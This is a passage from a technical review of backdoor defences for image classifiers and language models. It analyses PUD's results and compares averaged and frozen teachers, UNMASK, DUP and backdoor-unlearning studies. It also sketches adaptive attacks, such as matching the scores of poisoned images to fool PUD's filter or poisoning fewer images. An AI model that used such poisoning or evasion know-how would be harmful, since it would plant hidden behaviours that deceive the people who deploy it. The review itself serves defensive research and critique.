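At a decay of 0.999, the share takes 1,000 updates, or about 26 passes, to fall to 37%. If each round makes one pass over the adversarial examples and one over the unaltered images, this takes about 13 rounds. As the last row shows, the result depends heavily on whether "a few steps" means passes or updates. Five passes at a decay of 0.99 remove most of the infected weights, while three updates hardly change anything.

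These figures describe weights, and the ASR need not fall in proportion to them. Still, a teacher whose weights had barely changed would work badly for all three of its uses. As the final model, it would probably still have the backdoor. As a source of targets, it would often give the attacker's answer on adversarial examples, as in the last row of the table for the student's loss.

Its scores would also be less reliable for detecting poisoned images. Suppose the scores in the earlier example had moved only a tenth of the way from the infected model's to the repaired teacher's. The poisoned cat would have scores of 1.4, 0.2 and 7.3, and its C would be 0.998 instead of 0.294, while the clean cat's C would be just under 1.000. The test would still rank the two images correctly, but ordinary variation among clean images could easily hide such a small gap.

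This calculation rests on one reading of the algorithm. Niu and colleagues report no such failure, and on CIFAR-10 their finished models have an ASR of about 1% or less in most tests. A teacher with 90% infected weights is unlikely to achieve that, so their implementation probably updates the teacher more often or starts it differently. Readers can check the lines that create the teacher and call the averaging step in the released code, a Python repository listed as public on the GitHub profile of John-niu-07.

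Starting the average from the first repaired student would remove the infected copy, but the teacher would still change slowly. With one update per round and a decay of 0.99, that first student would still make up 91% of the teacher nine updates later. If most of the backdoor disappears in the first round, the teacher might be free of it but still miss most of the later gains in adversarial robustness. A warm-up like the one in SEAT would avoid both problems better.

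A defender can check for a slow teacher without knowing the trigger by measuring how far the student's and teacher's weights have each moved from the infected model's. If the teacher has moved only a few percent as far as the student, the defender should test the student separately before choosing which network to keep.

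## Progressive Unified Defense: what the measurements show

Niu and colleagues tested PUD on CIFAR-10, GTSRB traffic signs, and ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They infected 18-layer residual networks with five attacks: BadNets, Blend, SIG, the dynamic attack and WaNet. For each repair, they gave PUD a random 10% of the poisoned training data. On CIFAR-10, this was 5,000 images, about 500 of them with a trigger. They gave the competing methods a clean sample half the size of PUD's.

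### Backdoor removal

On CIFAR-10, the infected models had attack success rates (ASR) of at least 98.96%, and repair with PUD reduced this to between 0.31% and 1.44%. The table compares PUD with its predecessor, progressive erasing, on the same kind of poisoned sample. It also includes the simplified version of PUD, which has no averaged teacher and is meant for defenders with clean data.

| Attack | ASR, progressive erasing | ASR, PUD | ASR, clean-data version | ACC, progressive erasing | ACC, PUD | ACC, clean-data version |
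|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.41% | 1.44% | 1.09% | 87.91% | 93.34% | 94.20% |
| Blend | 1.15% | 0.55% | 0.93% | 90.88% | 92.01% | 93.98% |
| SIG | 3.53% | 0.31% | 1.39% | 89.35% | 92.48% | 93.35% |
| dynamic | 0.57% | 0.53% | 1.12% | 92.33% | 92.32% | 93.01% |
| WaNet | 0.83% | 0.76% | 0.46% | 93.84% | 94.07% | 94.32% |

PUD's ASRs were similar in the other tests, at 0.21% to 0.92% on GTSRB, 0.31% to 1.52% on the ImageNet classes, and 0.60% to 1.32% in all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. A few competitors did better in individual tests. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and then removes the neurons that respond to it, had the lowest ASR against BadNets on all three datasets. It failed against the dynamic attack and WaNet, which have no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

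Averaging can't be necessary for this result, because the clean-data version doesn't use it and still left an ASR of only 0.46% to 1.39%, with higher clean accuracy than PUD in every row. Niu and colleagues point out that PUD's poisoned sample sometimes gave a lower ASR than the clean one, but it also contained more clean images (about 4,500, compared with 2,500).

The clean-data figures don't come from a new experiment either. They match, to two decimal places, those Mu and colleagues published two years earlier for progressive erasing with clean data. The results for most competing methods also match the ones published then.

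At this level, ASR is also a poor measure of how much of a backdoor remains, because a network without a backdoor also misclassifies some images as the target class. If a network is right about 92% of CIFAR-10 images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.9% of images from other classes to the target. Real errors are less even, since networks confuse cats with dogs more than with ships. Still, most of the ASRs in the table are close to what an uninfected network of the same accuracy would produce, so the differences between them are weak evidence of which method removes backdoors best.

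### What each part of the method adds

Niu and colleagues added the three new parts to progressive erasing one at a time, using the Blend attack on CIFAR-10. The table of these results is the only one in their paper that gives both ASR and robust accuracy (RACC) for the same models. They give no unit for the overhead.

| Method | ACC | ASR | RACC | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infected model | 94.67% | 100.0% | 0.24% | – |
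| progressive erasing | 90.88% | 1.15% | 50.64% | 346 |
| with averaged teacher | 90.36% | 0.84% | 56.74% | 419 |
| with SPECTRE | 92.36% | 1.02% | 61.13% | 457 |
| with unlearning | 90.61% | 0.48% | 50.67% | 401 |
| PUD (all three) | 92.01% | 0.55% | 59.35% | 664 |

Most of the adversarial robustness comes from fine-tuning on adversarial examples, which PUD's predecessor, progressive erasing, already does. Progressive erasing raised RACC from almost nothing to 50.64% without any averaging. Niu and colleagues' own figures show that it already provided much of the protection against both attacks that they present as PUD's main advantage over it.

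The averaged teacher mainly helped against adversarial examples. It raised RACC by 6.10 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.52 points. Zhang and colleagues gained less, 4.00 points under PGD, when they used a teacher in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In the present experiment, the teacher lowered ASR by only 0.31 points, or about 28 of the 9,000 triggered test images, and ASR was close to the rate expected from ordinary mistakes both with and without it.

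It is less clear how the teacher helped, because adding it changes the student's targets, the final model and the filtering all at once. Niu and colleagues don't report the RACC of the student trained alongside it, which would separate the effect of the targets from that of the final model. They attribute SPECTRE's gain of 10.49 points to the size of the extra dataset after filtering, since SPECTRE removes only images it identifies as poisoned with high confidence and so leaves more for adversarial fine-tuning. If so, the teacher could have added some of its six points by ranking images more accurately and leaving more of them in the dataset. A count of the images left after each round would help to settle this.

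PUD was less robust than progressive erasing with only SPECTRE added, at 59.35% compared with 61.13%. The gains from adding each part separately sum to 16.62 points, but the full method gained only 8.71. Since unlearning alone left RACC unchanged, the most natural explanation is that the teacher adds nothing once SPECTRE is in place, or even does slight harm. Unlearning might also behave differently when combined with the other parts. Testing SPECTRE with the teacher and SPECTRE with unlearning would distinguish these explanations. Without those tests, the ablation shows that averaging improved the older method, but not that it improves PUD.

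Unlearning lowered ASR the most, to 0.48%. At 90.61% clean accuracy, ASR would be about 1.04% if the model's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong classes, so the model seems to avoid the target class on triggered images even when it misclassifies them. This fits how unlearning works, since it supplies no replacement label. SPECTRE was the only part that raised clean accuracy, which suggests that PUD's advantage in clean accuracy over progressive erasing also comes from better filtering.

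PUD's teacher increased the overhead by 21%, whereas SEAT's average added less than 1% to the training time. SEAT never uses its average during training, while PUD has to run the teacher on the student's adversarial examples. PUD's three parts together nearly doubled the overhead.

Niu and colleagues report one figure per entry, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy varied by about a quarter of a point between runs of full adversarial training. Fine-tuning on 5,000 images may well vary more, since the random sample changes along with the order of the batches. A six-point gain is probably larger than this variation, but the 1.78-point gap between PUD and the SPECTRE variant might not be. The ablation also covers only Blend, which isn't the most informative attack for the backdoor side of the question, because progressive erasing had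 already reduced its ASR to 1.15%. BadNets and SIG, at 3.41% and 3.53%, left more room for a teacher to lower the ASR.

The progress curves fit the two-stage account of PUD fairly well. ASR fell quickly in the first rounds, while clean and robust accuracy kept rising afterwards. The same pattern would appear if removing the backdoor were easier than building adversarial robustness, so the curves don't show that one stage causes the next.

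### How many poisoned images the filters find

The combination of SPECTRE and the cosine test found nearly every poisoned image. In the small extra dataset it caught 499 of 500 images with the BadNets trigger, and all 500 with Blend and with SIG. Niu and colleagues also counted the images found among 5,000 poisoned ones in the full training set:

| Attack | SPECTRE | Cosine test | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
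| BadNets | 4,259 | 4,941 | 4,992 |
| Blend | 4,824 | 4,960 | 4,996 |
| SIG | 4,849 | 4,956 | 5,000 |
| Blind | 4,093 | 4,988 | 5,000 |
| AdvDoor | 2,740 | 4,940 | 4,988 |

The last two attacks, Blind and AdvDoor, appear only in this test. Blind plants its backdoor through malicious code in the training program. AdvDoor's trigger is an adversarial perturbation that works on many images, which helps it evade filters that detect statistical outliers. SPECTRE, one such filter, missed nearly half of AdvDoor's images, while the cosine test missed only 60.

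A filter that misses only a few poisoned images can still fail as a defence. Niu and colleagues trained new networks on data that SPECTRE had cleaned, and the SIG backdoor still had an ASR of 98.17%. By the counts in the table, only 151 poisoned images remained, about 0.3% of the training set. The ASR was 93.08% for BadNets and 39.67% for Blend. PUD repairs the network after filtering, and its final ASRs in the same comparison were between 0.38% and 1.1%. This is good evidence that the repair steps are needed, although it doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution.

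Niu and colleagues write that they poisoned 500 training images for this comparison, but their table of counts lists 5,000. Their figures for progressive erasing against BadNets, Blend and SIG are identical to those of Mu and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of the training set. For WaNet, however, they give an ASR of 6.70%, while Mu and colleagues reported 0.86%. So the methods may not all have been tested on the same poisoned data.

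### Comparison with adversarial training

To test PUD as a defence against adversarial examples, Niu and colleagues compared it with adversarial training and TRADES under PGD:

| Dataset | Measure | Normal training | Adversarial training | TRADES | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ACC | 94.01% | 89.46% | 84.81% | 92.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | RACC | 0.01% | 77.49% | 71.07% | 76.13% |
| GTSRB | ACC | 99.36% | 92.16% | 94.3% | 98.45% |
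| GTSRB | RACC | 11.80% | 70.77% | 74.01% | 68.46% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | ACC | 98.67% | 94.31% | 91.26% | 94.54% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | RACC | 3.64% | 79.18% | 77.75% | 79.89% |

They conclude that PUD is competitive with the two established methods. It had the highest RACC of the three defences on the ImageNet classes, the second highest on CIFAR-10 and the lowest on GTSRB. Its clean accuracy was the highest of the three on every dataset, with a lead of 4.15 points on GTSRB.

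The table can't show that PUD balances clean and robust accuracy better, because adversarial training with a smaller perturbation limit also gives higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. Comparing the balance requires testing each method at several settings and plotting its clean accuracy against its robust accuracy as a curve.

More seriously, Niu and colleagues don't state the norm, the size limit or the number of PGD steps behind these figures. They report 77.49% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but an 18-layer network usually reaches about 52% under PGD at 8/255. Even the 2024 record model reached only 73.71%, although it faced AutoAttack. The test was almost certainly easier than PGD at 8/255, perhaps because of a smaller limit or a different norm. The perturbations in training were probably smaller too, because the adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of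 89.46%, and training at 8/255 usually gives such a network about 84%.

RACC may have been measured under an ℓ2 limit, since Niu and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks for their main analysis of infected models and added ℓ∞ attacks as a check. But they don't say that they measured RACC in the same way, and even an ℓ2 score means little unless the size of the limit is given.

They also don't explain why PUD scores 59.35% in the ablation and 76.13% in the comparison. The two models may have started with different backdoors, since the ablation used Blend, while the comparison's clean accuracy of 92.32% matches PUD's after the dynamic attack. Or the model in the comparison may have had more training data, because PUD can also use the whole filtered training set. Either difference could raise PUD's score, but neither would explain why the adversarial-training baseline is so high. The most likely explanation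 is that the comparison used a weaker PGD attack, which would account for both high scores.

Even 59.35% is hard to reconcile with a limit of 8/255. In Wang and Wang's experiments, an 18-layer network trained with SEAT on all of CIFAR-10 reached 56.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 83.70% on clean images. At that limit, PUD would have beaten SEAT on both measures after fine-tuning on a tenth of the images. The ablation's rows can still be compared with each other if they all used the same attack, but its figures don't seem comparable with those from other studies of adversarial training.

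The order of the baselines is also unusual. On CIFAR-10, TRADES scored 6.42 points below adversarial training, but it scored higher than adversarial training in experiments by Gowal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. TRADES also had lower clean accuracy here, so a badly chosen setting for it is a plausible cause.

PGD is the only attack in these tests, and it can seriously overstate the robustness of an averaged model. With an unsuitable learning-rate schedule, SEAT scored nearly nine points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack was four years old and publicly available when Niu and colleagues published their results, and they cite the paper that introduced it.

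The measurements also don't compare PUD with another defence against both attacks. The obvious one would repair the model with an existing method such as attention distillation, then train it adversarially on the same extra images. If that two-step defence matched PUD's ASR and RACC, a unified method would have little advantage beyond convenience.

### Independent tests of the predecessor

No other group appears to have published a test of PUD. The closest is a benchmark by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. They ran 16 repair methods, including progressive erasing, against eight attacks on three datasets and four network architectures. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and they repeated each setting with ten random samples. Progressive erasing is the same algorithm as PUD's clean-data version, so the benchmark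 tests that version but not PUD's averaged teacher.

Across all settings, progressive erasing left a similar median ASR to ordinary fine-tuning but lost more clean accuracy. Mu and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. In their BadNets test, for example, fine-tuning left a higher ASR and 8.38 points less clean accuracy than progressive erasing.

Two differences may explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Dunnett and colleagues used at most 1,000 clean images, while Mu and colleagues used 2,500, and progressive erasing lost more accuracy as the number of images fell. Dunnett and colleagues ran the original code with the published settings, or with the code's own values where the paper gave none. Mu and colleagues had adapted the perturbations to each attack but did not publish the values, so the benchmark probably tested the defence without that adaptation, which a real defender would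 also lack.

Progressive erasing's result was common. Only two of the fine-tuning methods clearly improved on plain fine-tuning, and no pruning method improved on the original one from 2018. One of those two was *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, which also trains on adversarial examples but focuses on those that fool both the infected and the repaired model. This suggests that the link between adversarial examples and backdoors is useful, but that the choice of examples matters.

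The benchmark also contradicts an assumption behind PUD's choice of attacks. Niu and colleagues say that dynamic attacks, whose triggers vary from image to image, are often much harder to defend against, but Dunnett and colleagues found that most methods removed them more successfully than attacks with fixed triggers. The hardest attacks were Blend and SSBA. PUD's experiments don't include SSBA, which hides a different, barely visible pattern in each image.

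A low ASR doesn't show that a repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. If the target class is "ship" and the model classifies a cat with the trigger as a dog, the attack counts as failed even though the classification is wrong. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, and found that even the two best methods often did poorly on it. Niu and colleagues don't report recovery accuracy, which would be particularly informative for PUD because unlearning can lower ASR just by steering triggered images away from the target class.

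### How much results differ between papers

Even the figures for well-known methods vary widely between papers. The table shows the ASR after three older methods repaired models infected with Blend. The second column comes from *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) and the third from *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025). Each of these papers proposes a new repair method. The first two columns are for CIFAR-10, and the third apparently is too. I-BAU searches for a single perturbation that fools the model on all images, then trains the model to resist it.

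| Repair method | Niu and colleagues | *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* | *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | 11.31% | 92.40% | – |
| attention distillation | 1.60% | 3.84% | 47.64% |
| I-BAU | 16.59% | 2.31% | 26.82% |

Fine-tuning removes most of the backdoor in one paper and almost none of it in another. The papers may differ in how strongly they blended in the trigger, how much clean data they used and how they tuned each method. PUD's 0.55% for Blend therefore can't be compared directly with the 4.87% that *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* reports for its own method. Neither of these papers appears to use PUD as a baseline.

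In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined how 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences, evaluated backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet-1K. Most tests used old attacks with visible patches and wrong labels. When Abad and colleagues tested representative defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than their published claims.

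By these standards, PUD's evaluation is better than many. It includes triggers that are hard to see, and it reports how much computation PUD needs, which the review found very few papers do. Its weakness is the choice of datasets. It uses ten ImageNet classes, which test larger images but not more classes, and in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark most methods did worse at restoring correct answers as the classification task became more complex.

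The source of the extra images matters too. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven repair methods with different kinds of clean data, running each experiment five times. Images the infected model had seen in training preserved clean accuracy best, but sometimes left more of the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning on them did little against Blend, while new images worked better. Synthetic images, brightened images and images from another collection lowered clean accuracy, especially with methods that fine-tune the whole network.

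PUD fine-tunes the whole network, and in all its experiments the extra images came from the original training data. Its clean accuracy of 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably close to the best case. The study's seven methods did not include PUD, and all its extra datasets were clean, so it does not show how a partly poisoned dataset from another source would affect PUD.

### Attackers who know the defence

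Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Niu and colleagues describe no such test for PUD. The closest they come is AdvDoor, an attack designed to evade older filters, not PUD's comparison of two models. They report only how many of AdvDoor's poisoned images PUD found, and leave the attack out of their comparison of the final models.

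Such tests are feasible. *UNIT* (2024), a repair method tested on 14 backdoor attacks, includes several. *DEFUSE* (2026), a defence for networks that learn image features without labels, is closer to PUD because it also uses cosine similarity to detect triggered images. It compares an image's features with those of a reconstruction, and a low similarity suggests a trigger. The adaptive attack used 20 steps of PGD, with a limit of 16/255, to make the two sets of features more alike. This reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.78. (AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.) Adding random noise to the images raised the AUROC to 0.90.

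An attacker could try something similar against PUD by altering the poisoned images until the infected model and a repaired one give them similar scores. The attacker doesn't have the defender's repaired model, but could make a substitute by running PUD on a copy of the infected model. If the altered images also got similar scores from the defender's two models, the filter would keep them, and PUD would continue training on them with the attacker's labels.

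A simpler strategy would be to poison fewer images. If the CIFAR-10 training set contained 50 poisoned images instead of 5,000, PUD's random 10% sample would include only about five. That might be too few to unlearn from, but a trigger such as the BadNets patch could still work because it needs only a few poisoned images.

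## When the starting model or the data is poisoned: averaged and frozen teachers compared

PUD's teacher averages students that start from an infected model and may train on poisoned data. Averaged networks are also standard in several methods for learning from unlabelled images and popular in fine-tuning language models. The data or the starting model can be bad in both fields, so their results are relevant to what an average preserves. Some recent backdoor defences instead use an unchanged copy of the infected model as the teacher.

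### Poisoned images without labels

Mean Teacher was developed for semi-supervised learning, which relies on unlabelled images. Practitioners often collect these in bulk without looking at each one, so an attacker can add poisoned images unnoticed. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) explains that the best methods guess a label for each unlabelled image and then train on the guess. The paper's attack needed control of only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, while attacks with the same goal on fully labelled data needed 1% if the attacker left the labels correct. Existing defences against poisoning were poorly suited to the problem.

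In Mean Teacher the guesses come from the averaged network, and averaging offers little protection against poison that stays in the data. Poisoned images come back in every epoch and push the weights the same way each time, so their effect doesn't cancel. Suppose they shift one of the student's weights by a fixed amount from the first update onwards, and the random choice of batches adds an independent error at every update. With a decay of 0.999, the teacher takes on 63% of the shift after 1,000 updates and 99% after 4,600, while averaging eventually shrinks the random error to about 2% of its size in the student. Real errors last for many updates, so averaging removes less of them than this.

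Self-supervised learning uses no labels. In MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, a network sees an altered version of an image and learns to match the features that a moving average of the network produces for another altered version. Jigsaw trains a network to rearrange shuffled pieces of an image, and RotNet trains one to recognise an image's rotation, both without an averaged network. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) counted false positives, which are images from other classes that a classifier built on the network assigns to the attacker's target class. After poisoning, false positives on triggered images rose a lot for MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, but not much for Jigsaw and RotNet.

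For one target class, BYOL had 70 false positives on triggered images after clean training and 3,682 after poisoned training, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed (59.96% and 60.60%). MoCo v2's false positives for the same class rose from 26 to 235. For another target class, the two methods' counts after poisoned training were much closer, at 289 and 243.

These results show that an averaged network doesn't prevent a backdoor, but they are weak evidence that averaging makes one more likely. All three vulnerable methods also train by matching features between images, and a trigger that appears in both images is an easy feature to match. Testing a feature-matching method without an averaged network would help separate the two explanations. The large differences between BYOL and MoCo v2, which both use an average, suggest that other parts of the method matter more than the averaging.

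Poisoned images are also harder to find in this kind of training. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence for labelled data, uses training loss to tell poisoned images from clean ones. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) found that it fails in semi-supervised learning because the losses on poisoned and clean unlabelled images are very similar. This makes sense if the target is the model's own guess, because the loss then measures only how far the student's prediction is from that guess, and a student and teacher that have both learned the backdoor both predict the attacker's label. PUD's cosine test avoids this problem by comparing the infected model with a repaired one, but the repair must already have begun to work.

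### Averaging during language-model fine-tuning

With language models, the starting model is often safer than the fine-tuned one. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding by Qi and others that a few adversarially designed training examples are enough to compromise a model's safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of safety during deep fine-tuning to gradient updates that improve the new task but tend to conflict with those that preserve safety.

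One remedy in the survey, subspace-oriented model fusion, combines the original aligned model with the fine-tuned one to restore the safeguards. An exponential moving average that starts from the aligned model does a cruder version of this throughout training. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, describe averaging as a popular way to steady language-model fine-tuning, where small batches can make the quality of the generated text swing widely. They also note a drawback: old weights bias the average and make it lag behind the student.

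The average can lag far behind the student. Three passes over 10,000 training examples in batches of 32 take 939 updates. If the student's weights moved in a straight line at constant speed over those updates, an average with a decay of 0.999 would end up 35% of the way from the starting model to the student, compared with 89% for a decay of 0.99.

If fine-tuning damages the model's refusals, an average that has moved only 35% of the way may still have most of them. If the starting model has a backdoor that fine-tuning is meant to remove, the same lag may preserve it, because the averaging rule acts on weights and includes no information about which behaviours are worth keeping.

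Block and Zhang propose BEMA, a correction that removes the bias old weights introduce into the average but keeps the reduction in noise. On standard language-model benchmarks, they report faster convergence and better final performance than with an ordinary average or no average. They present BEMA as a way to make training faster and more stable, so its effect on safety has to be inferred. If the average's lag behind the current weights protects a model's refusals, correcting the lag should weaken that protection. A defender repairing an infected model wants to remove the old weights' influence, and so should prefer the corrected average.

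A defender who can get a clean version of the model can also use blending against a backdoor. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, Fine-mixing, that blends an infected language model's weights with those of the clean pre-trained model and then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. The clean weights come from before the attack, so keeping more of them should weaken the backdoor. Many defenders don't have a clean version, so Hu and colleagues chose a different approach.

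### Frozen, current and averaged teachers

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen teacher, the current student and an averaged teacher within one method. The paper is about how a language model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and it includes no security tests.

In their method, the teacher and student are versions of the same model with different inputs. The student gets a question and writes an answer. The teacher gets the question and an expert's example answer, then computes how likely it would have been to choose each token (roughly, a word) of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Such examples raised the share of tasks that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved from 42% to 100% on a test of choosing the right software tool.

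On chemistry questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised the same model's accuracy from 32.1% to 66.2% but lowered its average score on six general benchmarks from 65.5 to 53.4. Self-distillation with an averaged teacher reached 70.2% on the chemistry questions and kept the general average at 64.5. Those gains belong to the whole method. To see what the choice of teacher contributed, Shenfeld and colleagues trained with three versions of it:

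| Teacher's weights | Result |
|---|---|
| frozen starting model | stable training, but consistently lower performance |
| current student | severe instability |
| moving average of the student | stable training and the best final performance |

The frozen teacher does worse because its answers don't improve as the student learns. Using the current student as the teacher fails because a small random change in its probabilities also changes its next targets, and the error can grow until training diverges. The averaged teacher follows the student's progress but smooths out sudden changes. Shenfeld and colleagues show this comparison only as training curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

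Zhang and colleagues saw no such instability when they used the current student as its own teacher in adversarial training, probably because their loss also included the correct labels, which keep the student stable even if its own predictions drift. Shenfeld and colleagues' loss contains no labels, so stability depends entirely on the teacher.

Their averaged teacher also depends mostly on recent updates. They tried decays of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, which average over roughly the last 20 to 100 updates. The medical task had about 20,000 training questions, and batches held at most 64, so a run had at least 313 updates. Even with a decay of 0.99, the starting model would make up only about 4% of the teacher after 313 updates. If the starting model had a backdoor, its weights would soon contribute little to the teacher, but the teacher would keep the backdoor for as long as the student did.

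A student can copy habits that make sense only in the teacher's situation, which matters to anyone who uses a teacher for security. Because the teacher can see an example or a text, it may open its answer with a phrase such as "Based on the text...". Some students picked up this harmless phrase and used it when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues largely suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer in the loss, which they call a heuristic fix.

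### A frozen infected model as the teacher

A frozen teacher never improves, which is its main weakness in continual learning. This matters much less in backdoor removal, because the infected model already behaves well on inputs without the trigger, and the defender wants the repaired model to behave the same way on all inputs. The danger is that the teacher can also pass on the backdoor. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* that this can happen during distillation from a fixed infected teacher, even if the student never trains on a malicious answer.

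Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid this by hiding the trigger from the teacher. The models they study start with a blank answer and fill in many words at a time. Their defence, UNMASK, makes two copies of the infected model and freezes one as the teacher. The teacher always gets a prompt x without the trigger, while the student gets the same prompt both with and without it. The student minimises

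KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x with trigger) ) + KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the answer. The first term teaches the student to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its normal answers.

This works only if the defender knows the trigger. Suppose that the infected model gives a normal answer with probability 0.99 on a clean prompt but only 0.05 on a triggered one, and otherwise gives the attacker's answer. At the start of training, teacher and student are identical, so the divergence depends only on their prompts:

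| Teacher's prompt | Student's prompt | Normal answer, teacher | Normal answer, student | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| with trigger | with trigger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| clean | with trigger | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2.91 |

The first row applies to a defender who has only clean prompts. The loss is already zero, so training changes nothing and the backdoor stays. In the second row, some prompts contain the trigger without the defender's knowledge, and the teacher gives the attacker's answer. Training pushes the student to change only in the third row. Averaging the teacher's weights would not help in the first two rows, because an average of identical models is the same model. Neural Attention Distillation could use clean images alone because its teacher had been fine-tuned and so differed from the student.

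UNMASK therefore has to find the trigger first. It measures each word's influence by blanking out that word and recording how much the predicted answer changes. It then multiplies the influence by m/(m + c) to get the word's score, where c is the probability the model gives the hidden word based on the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it gives that word when the whole prompt is blank. A word keeps only 5% of its influence if the context makes it 20 times more likely, but 91% if the context makes it ten times less likely. A trigger should score highly because it controls the answer but has little to do with the rest of the prompt.

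In tests on 40 infected models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It located the trigger more than 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained the student on 512 unlabelled clean prompts for 600 steps, updating only a small set of added weights. The average ASR fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the quality of answers to clean prompts 3.57 out of 5 before the repair and 3.56 after. The results were slightly worse for backdoors that bypass a model's safety training, where ASR was still 4% or 5%. In one setting the quality rating dropped from 3.76 to 3.38.

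The defence also depends on a triggered prompt appearing. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a detector with these error rates flags about 50 clean prompts along with it. Training the student to ignore a word from a clean prompt could be harmful, since the request may depend on that word. A cautious defender would first insert each suspicious word into other prompts and check whether it produces the same unwanted behaviour.

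Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to evade detection by keeping the model's initial predictions similar with and without the trigger. The attempt lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one type of backdoor in one model.

### The same repair for robots

*TMT* (2026) applies a frozen infected teacher to robot control. The models take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. One backdoor makes the robot open its gripper at the wrong moment, and another redirects it to a goal the attacker chose.

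A robot's actions change what its camera sees next, which makes clean and triggered inputs harder to compare. If the infected model controlled two simulated robots, one with the trigger in view and one without, they would soon be in different positions. The teacher therefore chooses actions from the clean view, and both robots carry them out. The two views then differ mainly by the trigger, and the student learns to produce the teacher's action from either view.

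The table shows how often the robot completed its original task with the trigger present, in a simulated benchmark of ten tasks, and how much its success rate without the trigger changed.

| Backdoor | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after | Change without trigger, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% | −2.2 |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | −0.4 |
| DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% | +0.4 |

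Like recovery accuracy for image classifiers, task success is a stricter measure than ASR. But the paper calls this evaluation preliminary. The repair also requires the defender to be able to reproduce the trigger in order to run the paired simulations, whereas the accompanying detector can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the trigger looks like.

### Pushing the student away from the teacher

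Hu and colleagues' method, DUP, instead trains the student to disagree with a frozen infected teacher on inputs that a detector has flagged as poisoned. A second loss term, computed on clean inputs with correct labels, preserves the student's accuracy. The defender needs examples of poisoned inputs but doesn't have to work out which part of them is the trigger. This is useful when the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure, which the defender can't simply delete.

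DUP was tested against four attacks on four language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. It left an attack success rate between 0% and 5.81%, the lowest of the four defences in all 16 combinations. Training only on clean inputs, without the disagreement term, kept clean accuracy high but left the backdoor largely unaffected. Using the disagreement term alone removed the backdoor but made the model unusable.

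The two highest remaining ASRs, 5.81% and 5.48%, occurred where the detector had missed 32% and 44% of the poisoned inputs. The detector also missed 32% in another case, but the final ASR there was only 1.43%.

Film reviews are a favourable test for this approach because there are only two labels, so a student that moves away from the attacker's answer must move towards the correct one. With more labels, or with free text, disagreement alone doesn't determine what the student should output instead. PUD's unlearning step has the same limitation, whereas UNMASK's teacher provides a normal answer to copy.

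### Removing triggers that the defender hasn't found

Removing one known backdoor sometimes removes others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with eight backdoors each. Each backdoor switched the output to French or German, changed it to capitals or lower case, made its tone positive or negative, or produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model without a teacher for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text that followed unchanged.

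In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. Removing a backdoor that produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors also survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, with an average attack success rate (ASR) near 100% afterwards. Training on the same web text without any triggers had no effect on ASR, so the models weren't simply forgetting their backdoors through further training.

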